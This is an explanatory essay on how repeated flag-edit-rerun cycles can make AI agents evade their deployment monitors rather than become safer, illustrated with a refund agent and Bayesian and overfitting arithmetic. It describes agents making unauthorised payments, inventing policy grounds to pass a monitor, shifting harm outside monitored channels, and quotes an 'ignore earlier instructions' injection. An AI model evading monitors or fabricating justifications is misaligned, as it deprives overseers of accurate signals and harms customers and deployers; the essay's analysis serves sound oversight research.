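# Human engineering iteration as optimization pressure against deployment monitors

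## How deployers adjust an agent until its monitor stops flagging it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move money. Some of their mistakes do harm, so many companies pair the agent with a monitor, which is a program, a second model or a person that reviews what the agent does and flags anything that looks harmful or forbidden. When the monitor flags something, engineers change the agent and run it again, and they often stop making changes once the flags stop.

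Adjusting an agent until its monitor stops flagging it is ordinary engineering, and it often works. But in each round engineers keep only the versions that the monitor passes, and a version can pass either because it behaves well or because the monitor misses its bad behavior. Researchers know this problem best from model training, where an automated process adjusts a model's weights to raise a score. Most companies that run agents never change the weights, and their engineers instead rewrite the text and code around the model by hand.

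### An agent that handles refunds

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. In the shop's agent, the model reads the customer's message, the tools look up the order and send the payment, and the instructions, or prompt, contain the refund policy. That policy might allow refunds only within 30 days of delivery and require a manager's approval above $200. The scaffold is the code that connects these parts and sets the model's memory and permissions. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and can change it. A configuration is one complete version of the system, including its model, prompt, tools, scaffold and monitor settings.

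The monitor reads each session, which consists of one customer's conversation and the agent's tool calls, and flags payments that the policy does not authorise. Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president for software cybersecurity, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The account is second-hand, relayed by DigitalToday from a CNBC report, and names no company. Viswesan attributed the behaviour to automated decisions made in unexpected situations, not to a technical defect. Customers can also try to trigger unauthorised payments, as in the OpenAI guide's hypothetical message telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send $1,000.

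A monitor that can also step in is a guardrail. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail system from Oracle, has four possible responses to an action: let it through, send the agent feedback so it can correct itself, pause for a person's confirmation, or block it. When several checks disagree about the same action, the system applies the strictest response. Pausing is the usual choice for actions that involve money. *Guardrails and human review*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, gives the example of an agent that must wait for a person's approval before cancelling an order, and the company's guide for product teams treats large refunds the same way.

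The information available to a monitor depends on where the deployer can attach it. Kachuee and colleagues distinguish agents whose tool calls a guardrail can intercept from "opaque" ones, such as a third-party service that exposes only its incoming and outgoing messages. If the shop's agent passes a case to an outside payments agent, the monitor may have access to only the request and the reply.

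### From flag to release

Suppose the monitor flags a session in which the agent paid $150 to a customer whose 30 days had run out. An engineer reads the transcript and decides whether the flag is right and, if it is, what went wrong. Perhaps the order tool returned no delivery date and the agent guessed one. The engineer then edits a sentence in the prompt, a limit inside the payment tool, a check in the scaffold, or the settings of the monitor itself, and reruns the flagged session, and perhaps a few others, on the new configuration. If no flag appears, the shop releases the new version to its customers, and the next flags come from their sessions.

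These steps don't require anyone to check whether the unauthorised payments have stopped, and the rerun shows only whether the monitor still flags them.

Practitioners describe the loop similarly. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five people who build applications on language models, including banking chatbots and tools that summarise call-centre conversations. Developers would find a failure, add a rule to the prompt, do a quick check, and then find the next failure. One recalled, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts." Their test sets were often informal collections. Another interviewee preferred to put guardrails in the prompt because they could then respond faster to new attacks.

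Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a larger survey suggests the same pattern. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners behind 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. It found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of tuning weights, 79% built prompts by hand, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Three quarters of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. The percentages are rough, since the respondents lean towards the researchers' own networks and the data stop in November 2025, but they suggest that people, rather than training algorithms, were doing most of the adjusting.

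Software can run this loop too. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes an "Evolution Agent" that reviews records of past runs, traces failures to parts of the system and proposes revisions, such as a new prompt, an added check or a changed permission rule. The agent's list of things to diagnose includes permission denials alongside cost, delays and failed tests. This grouping is questionable because a denial may mean that a rule is badly written or that a sound rule has just stopped an unauthorised payment. Counting every denial as a failure creates pressure to loosen both kinds of rule.

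The monitor changes too. Kachuee and colleagues tuned their guardrails' prompts in the same kind of automated loop, in which an optimising agent studied failures, proposed revisions and verified them on separate development data.

### Four ways a flag disappears

After an edit, the flag on late refunds is gone. Four quite different things could have happened.

The agent may have stopped making late refunds because the order tool now returns the delivery date and the agent applies the 30-day rule. This is the desired result, though a clumsy edit can also make the agent refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

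Or the agent may now be making payments in a way the monitor doesn't read. For example, the shop may have given the agent a second way to compensate customers after they complained about refusals. If the monitor reads only the refund tool, it won't flag payments made the other way.

The agent may also keep making the same payments but word them differently or split them into parts, so that the monitor classifies them as harmless. For example, an engineer might sensibly tell the agent always to state the policy ground for a refund. The agent may then write a plausible ground for every refund, even when none exists, and a monitor that gives weight to the explanation will pass them. The AI company Anthropic designed against this in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier, a model that decides whether each risky action may go ahead, receives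 the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching real cases of overreach. Without them, however, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but took something the user had said as approval for more than it covered. If the shop's monitor has the same weakness, any edit that fills transcripts with apparent authorisation will lower the flag count, whether or not the payments change.

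Finally, the monitor may have changed while the agent behaves exactly as before. The shop can raise the threshold of suspicion at which the monitor flags, narrow its scope to skip small payments, or exempt a class of customers. Users of Claude Code do something similar with its permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed altogether.

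| What changes | Flag rate | Actual harm | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful behaviour stops | Falls | Falls | Holds if the edit is narrow; drops if the agent also refuses valid refunds |
| The behaviour moves outside what the monitor reads | Falls | Stays, or grows because nobody now steps in | Holds |
| The behaviour takes a form the monitor reads as harmless | Falls | Stays, or grows because nobody now steps in | Holds |
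| The monitor's threshold, scope or exceptions change | Falls, often furthest, because false alarms go too | Stays if only false alarms go; grows if a guardrail had been stopping some of it | Often rises, because fewer valid refunds get held up |

Evasion means that the flags disappear while the harmful behaviour remains, whether or not anyone intended it. The engineer who asked for policy grounds wanted better records, and the agent followed that instruction.

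### Why deployers want fewer flags

Most flags are wrong, even when the monitor is good. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 sessions a week and 20 of them contain an unauthorised payment. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- true flags: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- false alarms: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- misses: 20 − 18 = 2

So the staff receive about 118 flags, and about 85% of them are for sessions in which neither the customer nor the agent did anything wrong. This happens because there are 499 harmless sessions for every harmful one, so a small error rate on the harmless sessions produces more flags than a high catch rate on the harmful ones.

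Every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, and if the monitor is a guardrail, it also holds up a refund that the shop owes. The longer the task, the more likely a false alarm becomes. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action for its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. For that reason, Claude Code lets the session continue after a block. The agent receives the refusal and can try a safer route, and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

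False alarms also make people less careful about the alerts they review. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and many seem to click by reflex. An outside vendor ran a test for the company with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a product to promote here, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own code. Still, one would expect people to become less careful after approving 50 harmless requests. An engineer who removes false alarms may therefore make the remaining flags more effective.

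Reducing a monitor's flags usually means missing more harmful actions. Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter caught. The filter alone wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second stage, false alarms drop to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. If the shop's monitor had those error rates per session, adding the second stage would cut weekly flags from about 867 to about 57 and raise missed harmful sessions from roughly one to roughly three. Many deployers would accept the extra misses, and could defend that choice, since nobody reads 867 flags a week with care. Anthropic advises against relying on the classifier in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

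Kachuee and colleagues formalise this balance as minimising the success rate of attacks while keeping the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks at or above a floor based on its performance without guardrails. A shop faces the same problem when it tries to reduce unauthorised payments without turning away honest customers.

### Why the count cannot tell these changes apart

In the shop example, a fall from 118 weekly flags to 100 after an edit could have at least three causes. The agent may have stopped making unauthorised payments, leaving only the false alarms on 1% of 10,000 harmless sessions. All 20 harmful sessions may have continued, but outside what the monitor reads or in a form it treats as harmless, so that it flags them at the same 1% rate and the total is again 100. Or the monitor's threshold may have been raised. If that cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.84% and the catch rate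 to 80%, the monitor raises 84 false alarms and 16 true flags.

At these rates, the difference between two weekly counts varies by about 14 in either direction by chance alone, so a drop of 18 is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Reading each flag helps a little. With the higher threshold, staff would find that 16 of the remaining flags are genuine and learn that the harm continues. But they could not tell a real repair from evasion, because all 100 flags are false in both cases. The difference is in the 9,900 unflagged sessions, which contain no unauthorised payments after a repair but about 20 after evasion. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a team that reviews only flagged work keeps its monitor's misses out of its data. Finding those misses takes a lot of reading, because harmful sessions are rare. Even if all 20 are there, someone who reads 100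 unflagged sessions at random will find nothing wrong about four times in five.

A deployer can't reliably use a monitor's past catch rate to estimate how many harmful sessions remain once the monitor stops flagging any. A 90% catch rate, for example, would come from harmful sessions that somebody had already found under an earlier configuration. Anthropic's 17% miss rate rests on 52 real actions, collected from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it covers only behaviour that somebody noticed. After engineers have spent weeks removing whatever the monitor catches, the remaining harm may be very different from the harm in the test set, and the old catch rate may not apply to it. The probability that a passing agent is safe also depends on how common safe configurations were among those the engineers tried.

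### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The shop uses the flag rate as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for safety, but when engineers work to lower the flag rate, it can fall without the agent becoming safer. Jarmak gives a small example from a tool for scoring coding agents. For one day the tool rewarded an agent for the share of relevant files it returned, so an agent could earn a perfect score by returning every file. Optimization pressure is any process that repeatedly favours versions of a system that score better on a measure. Jarmak thinks a team applies it to the monitor when it rewrites prompts and filters until the warnings stop, whatever the team calls its work. Jarmak infers this from experiments on model training and did not observe such teams. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought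 Monitoring* (2025) similarly argues that developers who never train against a monitor still favour the problems it misses if they patch the ones it finds. Yet patching problems is also how developers make a system safer, and the refund agent did improve once it received the right delivery date. The unresolved question is when the loop of flag, edit and rerun makes an agent safer, and when it only selects for behaviour that the monitor misses.

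## What keeping only the versions that pass does to the odds of safety

The chance that a passing version is safe depends on how common safe versions were to begin with and on how often safe and unsafe versions each pass. It also depends on whether engineers discard a failing version, repair it, or change it just enough to pass the monitor.

### How much a pass is worth

Let p be the share of safe configurations among those the engineers try, a the probability that a safe one passes, and b the probability that an unsafe one passes. Of all the configurations tried, a share pa is safe and passes, and a share (1 − p)b is unsafe and passes. So:

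P(safe | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a version is safe after it passes equal the odds before, p to (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio a/b, where a is the probability that a safe version passes and b is the probability that an unsafe one does. If safe and unsafe versions pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott gave an example about training whole models. A developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, discarding any model that fails and trying another idea. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, while 900 are misaligned and 90 of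 those also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Drawing more models doesn't change the share of passing models that are aligned, which stays at half. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derived an exact formula for a similar procedure, in which a language model drafts several answers and submits one that an imperfect checker accepts. The chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. With MacDermott's numbers, each draw has an 18% chance of passing, so ten draws give an 86% chance of at least one pass and a 43% chance of getting an aligned model. More draws bring that 43% closer to 50%, but never above it.

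For the shop's refund agent, b can be far higher than the monitor's 10% miss rate. The unsafe version made unauthorised payments in only 20 of 10,000 sessions. If an engineer tries it on 50 random sessions, the monitor will catch an unauthorised payment only about 9% of the time, so b is about 91%. Even if staff correctly dismiss every false alarm, so that all safe versions pass, a pass raises the chance of safety only from 10% to 11%. Getting b down to 10% would take about 1,280 sessions. Rerunning the session that the monitor flagged is a better check for that fault, but a poor check for others.

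### Discarding a failure or training it away

In MacDermott's next scenario, the developer responds to a failure by adding a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, which pushes the model towards passing. The test is also easy to get around, because for every misaligned model that fails, a slightly different misaligned one passes. MacDermott concludes that a passing model would now probably have only a 10% chance of being aligned. Training would turn almost every failure into a pass without changing the model's aims, so a and b would both approach 100% and the formula would return the original 10%.

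The 50% follows from Bayes' rule because the test only sorts the models and plays no part in producing them. Pass rates measured on models from the list therefore still apply to the ones the developer keeps. The 10% is a judgement about training. The penalty might lead to a disguised model or an aligned one, and the numbers in the example don't determine which, as MacDermott acknowledged. Experiments on training against monitors are a better guide than the arithmetic.

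MacDermott also gave an everyday version. Alice and Bob each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Alice stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but lets people prepare for it by putting up a poster with the prize and the sentence, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

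### Repair and disguise

An engineer who edits the refund agent falls between these cases, neither discarding the failing version nor training its weights. The following illustration is invented but starts from MacDermott's numbers. Engineers disguise each failing version with probability e, meaning their edits get it past the monitor without changing whether it is safe. Otherwise they discard it. Like evasion, disguise here implies no intent. The pass rate rises from 10% to 0.1 + 0.9e for unsafe versions and from 90% to 0.9 + 0.1e for safe ones.

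Engineers also fix things, so let f be the probability that they turn a failing version into a safe one that passes.

| Disguise (e) | Repair (f) | Versions that pass | Passing versions that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 26% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 59% | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 51% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 51% | 34% |

Disguising one failure in ten cuts the safe share from 50% to 35%, because there are so many unsafe failures to disguise. Repair can more than make up for this. But the same number of versions pass in the last two rows, so a deployer who only counted passes couldn't tell a team that mostly repairs from one that mostly disguises.

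Among initially unsafe versions that pass after an edit, the ratio of repaired to disguised ones is f to e. If that ratio is higher than the odds of safety among versions that pass unedited, editing failed versions leaves a larger share of passing versions safe than discarding them does. In MacDermott's example those odds are even, so repairs only need to outnumber disguises. With a better monitor, repairs must outnumber disguises by more. If only 1% of unsafe versions passed, 91% of passing versions would be safe without any editing, and repairs would have to outnumber disguises by about ten to one. The edits that raised the safe share from 50% to 66% would then lower it from 91% to 79%.

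Many teams never discard a version but keep editing it until it passes. The share of released versions that are safe then depends only on the ratio between the chances of repair and disguise in each round. If those chances are 30% and 10%, 71% of the versions eventually released are safe. If they are 3% and 1%, the share is the same but the work takes longer. This assumes the ratio stays constant from round to round, but repeated feedback from one monitor may gradually fit the system to that monitor's errors.

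How engineers use a flag affects the ratio. They can try changes more or less at random and keep whichever lowers the flag count, or they can find out what caused the flag and fix that. The engineer who traced the late refund to a missing delivery date had a specific fault to repair, whereas someone who rewords the prompt until the flag goes away may or may not fix the underlying fault.

Medical statistics uses the same formula. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) calculates the probability that a published finding is true from the share of true hypotheses among those tested, the error rates of the statistical test, and a bias term, u. The bias term is the share of analyses that should have produced no finding but that researchers report as findings anyway, for example after changing the outcome measure or leaving out some patients. It corresponds to e. With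 MacDermott's numbers and u = 0.1, Ioannidis's formula gives 35%, as in the table.

In a reply to critics under the same title, Ioannidis (2007) showed how bias limits even a perfect test. If 10% of versions are safe and engineers disguise one in ten of the unsafe ones so that they pass, then only 53% of passing versions are safe, even if the monitor makes no mistakes on undisguised versions. Improving such a monitor further helps only if it makes failures harder to disguise.

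### Rerunning a version until it passes

Language models are partly random, so a configuration that fails on one run may pass on the next without any edit. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing each independent run. Its chance of passing at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If engineers accept a version after a single pass in up to ten runs, b rises from 10% to 65%. Nearly every safe version also passes, and the safe share of accepted versions falls from 50% to about 15%.

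Scientists face this problem when several teams test the same hypothesis and attention goes to the one positive result. Ioannidis's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, where about ten variants have a real link. A statistically significant result in a single study raises the probability of a real link from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and one of them gets a significant result, the probability rises to only 1.5 in 10,000.

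A 10% pass rate could also mean that one unsafe version in ten always passes and the other nine never do. Rerunning would then make no difference. Iyengar covers both possibilities by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance, and real checkers seem to fall in between. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

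If the runs are independent, a stricter rule lets the deployer benefit from the randomness. When a version has to pass all three runs, 73% of safe versions pass but only 0.1% of unsafe ones, and about 99% of accepted versions are safe. The extra runs don't help if the monitor makes the same mistake every time.

### Versions that succeed or fail together

MacDermott's 50% figure assumes that each idea on the list has an independent 10% chance of working. Critics replied that ideas from the same research community probably share their flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. That probability falls to 10% if one model fails before another passes, and to about 1% after two failures. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes ends up with an aligned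 model only 10% of the time, because when no idea works, a misaligned model eventually passes.

The reply is that redrawing was meant to help only when some ideas work and others don't. Even if alignment is easy, some ideas will probably fail, and a test would help to reject them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the 50%, because if attempts share a flaw, an earlier failure is evidence against the next attempt.

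When a language model tries a problem repeatedly, its attempts often fail together. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, tends to fail on the same ones. These are old models answering mathematics questions, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. But edited versions of a single refund agent have even more in common than two separate models do.

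*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern in software. A model wrote programs repeatedly until one passed a set of automated tests. It solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that took many attempts were mostly hard ones, where a passing program was more likely to contain a bug the tests missed. With a penalty for bad programs, further attempts soon did more harm than good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies models generating solutions to mathematics problems, proves that, under its assumptions, the expected false-positive rate of each additional sample rises with the number of samples drawn.

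A refund agent that first passes the monitor on its twelfth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on its first, unless the engineers can identify something they fixed in between.

### When safe versions are rare

A version that passes can still be unlikely to be safe if very few versions were safe to begin with. If 1% of versions are safe and safe ones are only twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, the odds of safety rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing version is safe about 2% of the time. MacDermott accepted this and argued that discarding failures is better than training against the test. That remains true at 2%, though a deployer could hardly release an agent on those odds.

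Several tests can do better if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Seven independent tests, each with a ratio of 2, give a combined ratio of 128, and a version that passed all seven would be safe about 56% of the time. Iyengar's result on the eight judges is a reason not to assume independence, since monitors built on similar language models may well miss the same things.

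In practice, safe versions are rarer for some faults than for others. Most sensible fixes will probably work when the order tool omits a delivery date, but if the agent gives in to persistent customers in ways nobody has fully described, most edits may leave some of that behaviour in place.

### Search guided by earlier results

Real engineers edit each version in response to the last failure rather than drawing versions at random, and they often try to minimize the flag count instead of stopping at a fixed standard. MacDermott acknowledged that ordinary validation, in which developers compare versions on data they didn't train on, works like this too. But validation still involves a good deal of trial and error, and MacDermott thinks that in practice, machine-learning models overfit much less to validation data than to training data.

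Choosing the best-scoring version has different consequences from accepting any version that passes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, proved that when a procedure draws k outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, selection reduces misbehaviour if higher-scoring outputs misbehave less often, and increases it if they misbehave more often. Either effect grows with k.

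For the shop, the flag count could favour either a genuine repair or a disguise. A genuine repair would still leave about 100 false alarms a week. Telling the agent to state a policy ground for every refund might hide the unauthorised payments and also cut the false alarms to 40. A team that released the version with the fewest flags would then choose the disguise, even though the monitor works well on the original agent.

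*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that selection from a fixed set of outputs can only return something the underlying model already produces, although rarer scoring errors are more likely to appear in a larger sample. A disguise that occurs once in 10,000 drafts has a 0.1% chance of appearing among ten drafts and about a 10% chance among 1,000. Editing the prompt doesn't have this limit, because it can make the same disguise common, and the new prompt then applies to every later customer.

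Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated repeated selection among models, with and without changes between rounds. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a test score and a separate true value. Models with higher test scores were more likely to be copied into the next generation. Under the strongest selection, letting copies pick up new beliefs raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. When copies could pick up new beliefs, stronger selection slightly lowered the average true value, from −0.06 to −0.08. Much of the result comes from the assumption that a cluster of harmful beliefs scored as well on the test as beneficial ones. The simulation illustrates how variation helps selection find high scores, but it does not estimate how often real edits are disguises.

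Guided search can also fix the underlying problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods reduced the targeted behaviour, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark held out from the search. If the agents had mainly found ways around the benchmarks they could see, results on the held-out benchmark would probably have improved much less. The visible and held-out benchmarks could share blind spots, and these agents were changing models' weights, not prompts. Still, the result is good evidence that searching against a measure doesn't have to produce models that only hide the problem.

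### Tests that overlap with training

A published response to MacDermott disputes that measures used in training can be cleanly separated from measures held back for testing. Almost any training objective rewards some behaviour that resembles alignment, and the training data may include text about safety tests. A test that nobody deliberately trained against may therefore be weaker than it looks.

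The response also points out that training changes both parts of the formula. It may make a test less informative while making safe models more common, so the odds of safety depend on the combined effect. Suppose training towards a test raises the share of safe models from 10% to 40% but lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2. A passing model is then safe 57% of the time, compared with 50% from discarding failed models and redrawing. If the share rises only to 20%, a passing model is safe 33% of the time. MacDermott's comparison holds when a test is easy to get around and training on it doesn't improve the model, but it isn't a general rule against training on safety measures.

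At an 18% pass rate, a developer needs between five and six draws on average to get one pass. That is cheap for a prompt but perhaps unaffordable for a large training run. A developer who can afford only one attempt has more reason to make it as good as possible, even if the test becomes less useful afterwards.

Selection lowers the odds of safety when unsafe versions pass the test more often than safe ones. The response's example is a measure that rewards a model for admitting few mistakes. An honest model with minor faults would do badly on it, while a dishonest one could pass by admitting nothing. If 50% of safe versions and 80% of unsafe ones passed, keeping only those versions would lower the safe share from 10% to about 6%. The shop could create this problem by flagging sessions in which the agent reports its own error.

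The response recommends using a good test and retries to learn which kinds of idea fail, instead of waiting for one version to pass. At the shop, an engineer who saw five rewordings of the refund policy fail would stop rewording it and look at the order tool.

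## How repeated feedback fits a system to its monitor

When an engineer edits the refund agent in response to a flag, the new version depends partly on the flagged sessions. If the engineer then tests it on the same sessions, a good result may mean that the agent has improved in general, or only that the edit suits those sessions. Statisticians call the second outcome overfitting. The overfitting is adaptive when people choose each new version based on earlier results from the same data.

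### How feedback multiplies the possible versions

Suppose the shop keeps 200 recorded conversations in which an early version of the agent made unauthorised payments. Engineers replay them with each new configuration and learn only whether the monitor raised fewer flags than it did for the best version so far. At the end, staff read all 200 outcomes for the final version and calculate its miss rate, the share of conversations in which the agent makes an unauthorised payment and the monitor doesn't flag it. The shop wants to know how close this is to the miss rate across all such conversations.

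If engineers had settled on the final version before seeing any results, only chance would separate the two rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits the probability that the measured rate is off by more than ε when there are n conversations:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For n = 200, the probability of an error above 9.6 percentage points is at most 5%.

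Feedback adds possibilities. After one yes-or-no verdict the engineer can go on to either of two versions, after two verdicts to any of four, and after k verdicts to any of 2^k. Twenty verdicts allow for more than a million final versions. The engineer builds only one of them, but which one depends on the 200 conversations, so the guarantee has to cover them all. The chance that at least one of the 2^k versions is off by more than ε is at most 2^k times the chance for a single version. Let d be the allowed chance of error. Setting

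2^k × 2 exp(−2nε²) = d

and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) used this counting argument to show that short feedback limits overfitting, however the analyst uses that feedback. The table gives the margin in percentage points for d = 5%. The smallest test set has 52 cases, the number of real harmful actions Anthropic used to measure its classifier's miss rate.

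| Yes-or-no verdicts | 52 cases | 200 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 26 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 41 | 21 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 61 | 31 | 4.4 |

With 200 cases, 20 verdicts roughly double the margin. The shop would need about 950 cases to return the margin to its size without feedback.

This is a worst case, because many of the million possible versions would behave almost identically, and engineers usually look for real improvements, not quirks of the test set. Some kinds of feedback also leave fewer possible versions. If engineers learn only whether each version passes, and stop at the first pass, 20 attempts can end in only 20 different versions, and the margin falls from 21 points to 13. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) apply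 similar counts to agents that revise themselves and reuse the same tests.

### How lucky results add up

A team can overfit to its test cases without memorising them, just by picking the version that scores best. If 20 versions of the agent all have a true miss rate of 30%, each measured rate on 200 conversations will typically fall within about 3 points of 30%, and the lowest of the 20 will be around 24%. A team that picks that version and reports its score understates the miss rate by about 6 points through luck alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and describes how it arises when developers tune a model's instructions or examples on the same test items they report.

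Feedback can make the error larger, because engineers can combine several edits that each seemed to help. Dwork and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, which were kept aside for checking. Each case had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into one predictor, which was over 63% accurate on the holdout. The holdout accuracy was too high because the analyst had used the holdout to check thousands of attributes and had kept ones that matched its labels partly by chance. Even so, the 13-point error was far below the 59 points that the formula allows for 10,000 verdicts on 10,000 cases.

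### When engineers see more than a yes or no

Most engineers see more than a yes-or-no verdict. The number of flags among 200 conversations can take 201 values, so one count can carry as much information as 7.7 yes-or-no verdicts. After 20 counts, the margin is 52 points. A list of which conversations raised a flag can carry as much information as 200 verdicts. The margin is 60 points after one such list and more than 100 points after three, when the formula no longer provides any guarantee.

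Written explanations and full logs give engineers even more detail. An engineer who reads that a customer got a late refund by mentioning a bereavement can write a rule about bereavements, or even a rule that fits only that customer. This detail makes overfitting easier, but it also makes proper repairs possible. The engineer who found the missing delivery date needed the log to find it.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested how much the detail of feedback matters on four sets of test questions for language models. They built thousands of "routers", each using a random rule to send each question to one of two models. They then combined the rules that had scored well into a final router. In one condition, they saw a new overall score only when a router set a record. In the other, they saw a router's separate scores for each type of task,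 unless an earlier router had done at least as well on every type.

With overall scores, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out questions in 48.5% of trials. With scores by task, that share rose to 95.2%, and on one benchmark it rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. A router has more ways to look best when there are more scores to lead on. Allouah and Duchi also proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but with enough criteria, it must grow with the square root of that number.

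These attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. No development team will try that many prompts by hand, but a monitor that reports separate results for fraud, privacy and policy violations still gives engineers the more revealing kind of feedback.

### Fitting the test cases and fitting the monitor

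The formula covers only the difference between the conversations the shop has tested and similar ones it hasn't, not mistakes in the measurement itself. If staff judge the payments themselves, a low miss rate on enough fresh conversations means the agent makes few unflagged payments, but if they only count the monitor's flags, a low count means only that there will be few flags.

In this invented example, the agent makes unauthorised payments in 60 of 200 conversations, and the monitor catches 90% of them and raises no false alarms. Engineers try three edits.

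| Edit | Flags in 200 old conversations | Flags in 200 fresh ones | Unauthorised payments in the fresh ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 | 60 |
| Exceptions copied from the flagged conversations | 5 | 50 | 56 |
| An instruction to state a policy ground for every refund | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| A working delivery date from the order tool | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The copied exceptions fit only the cases they were copied from, so the flags come back in fresh conversations. The instruction to state a policy ground exploits a systematic blind spot, because the monitor accepts plausible grounds in any conversation. No number of fresh conversations can distinguish that instruction from the working delivery date. To tell them apart, someone has to check the payments by another method.

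Engineers can learn about a blind spot from the monitor's output. If many flags come with the explanation that the agent cited no policy to justify its action, the obvious edit is to make the agent cite one. Software that rewrites prompts to raise a judge's score can find such weaknesses too.

A shop with live customers gets new conversations every week, so if an edit only fits old cases, new flags will soon prompt the engineers to change it. An edit that exploits a blind spot in the monitor will last, just as a real repair will. Repeated rounds on live traffic therefore tend to remove overfitting to old cases but leave overfitting to the monitor in place.

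### How much overfitting researchers have measured

Machine-learning researchers have run a similar loop for years, trying one model after another on the same public test set. As *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes, they often tune their models and report results on the same labels, because benchmark organisers may withhold the official test answers. Theory from 2015 gave reason to expect that many published gains came from overfitting.

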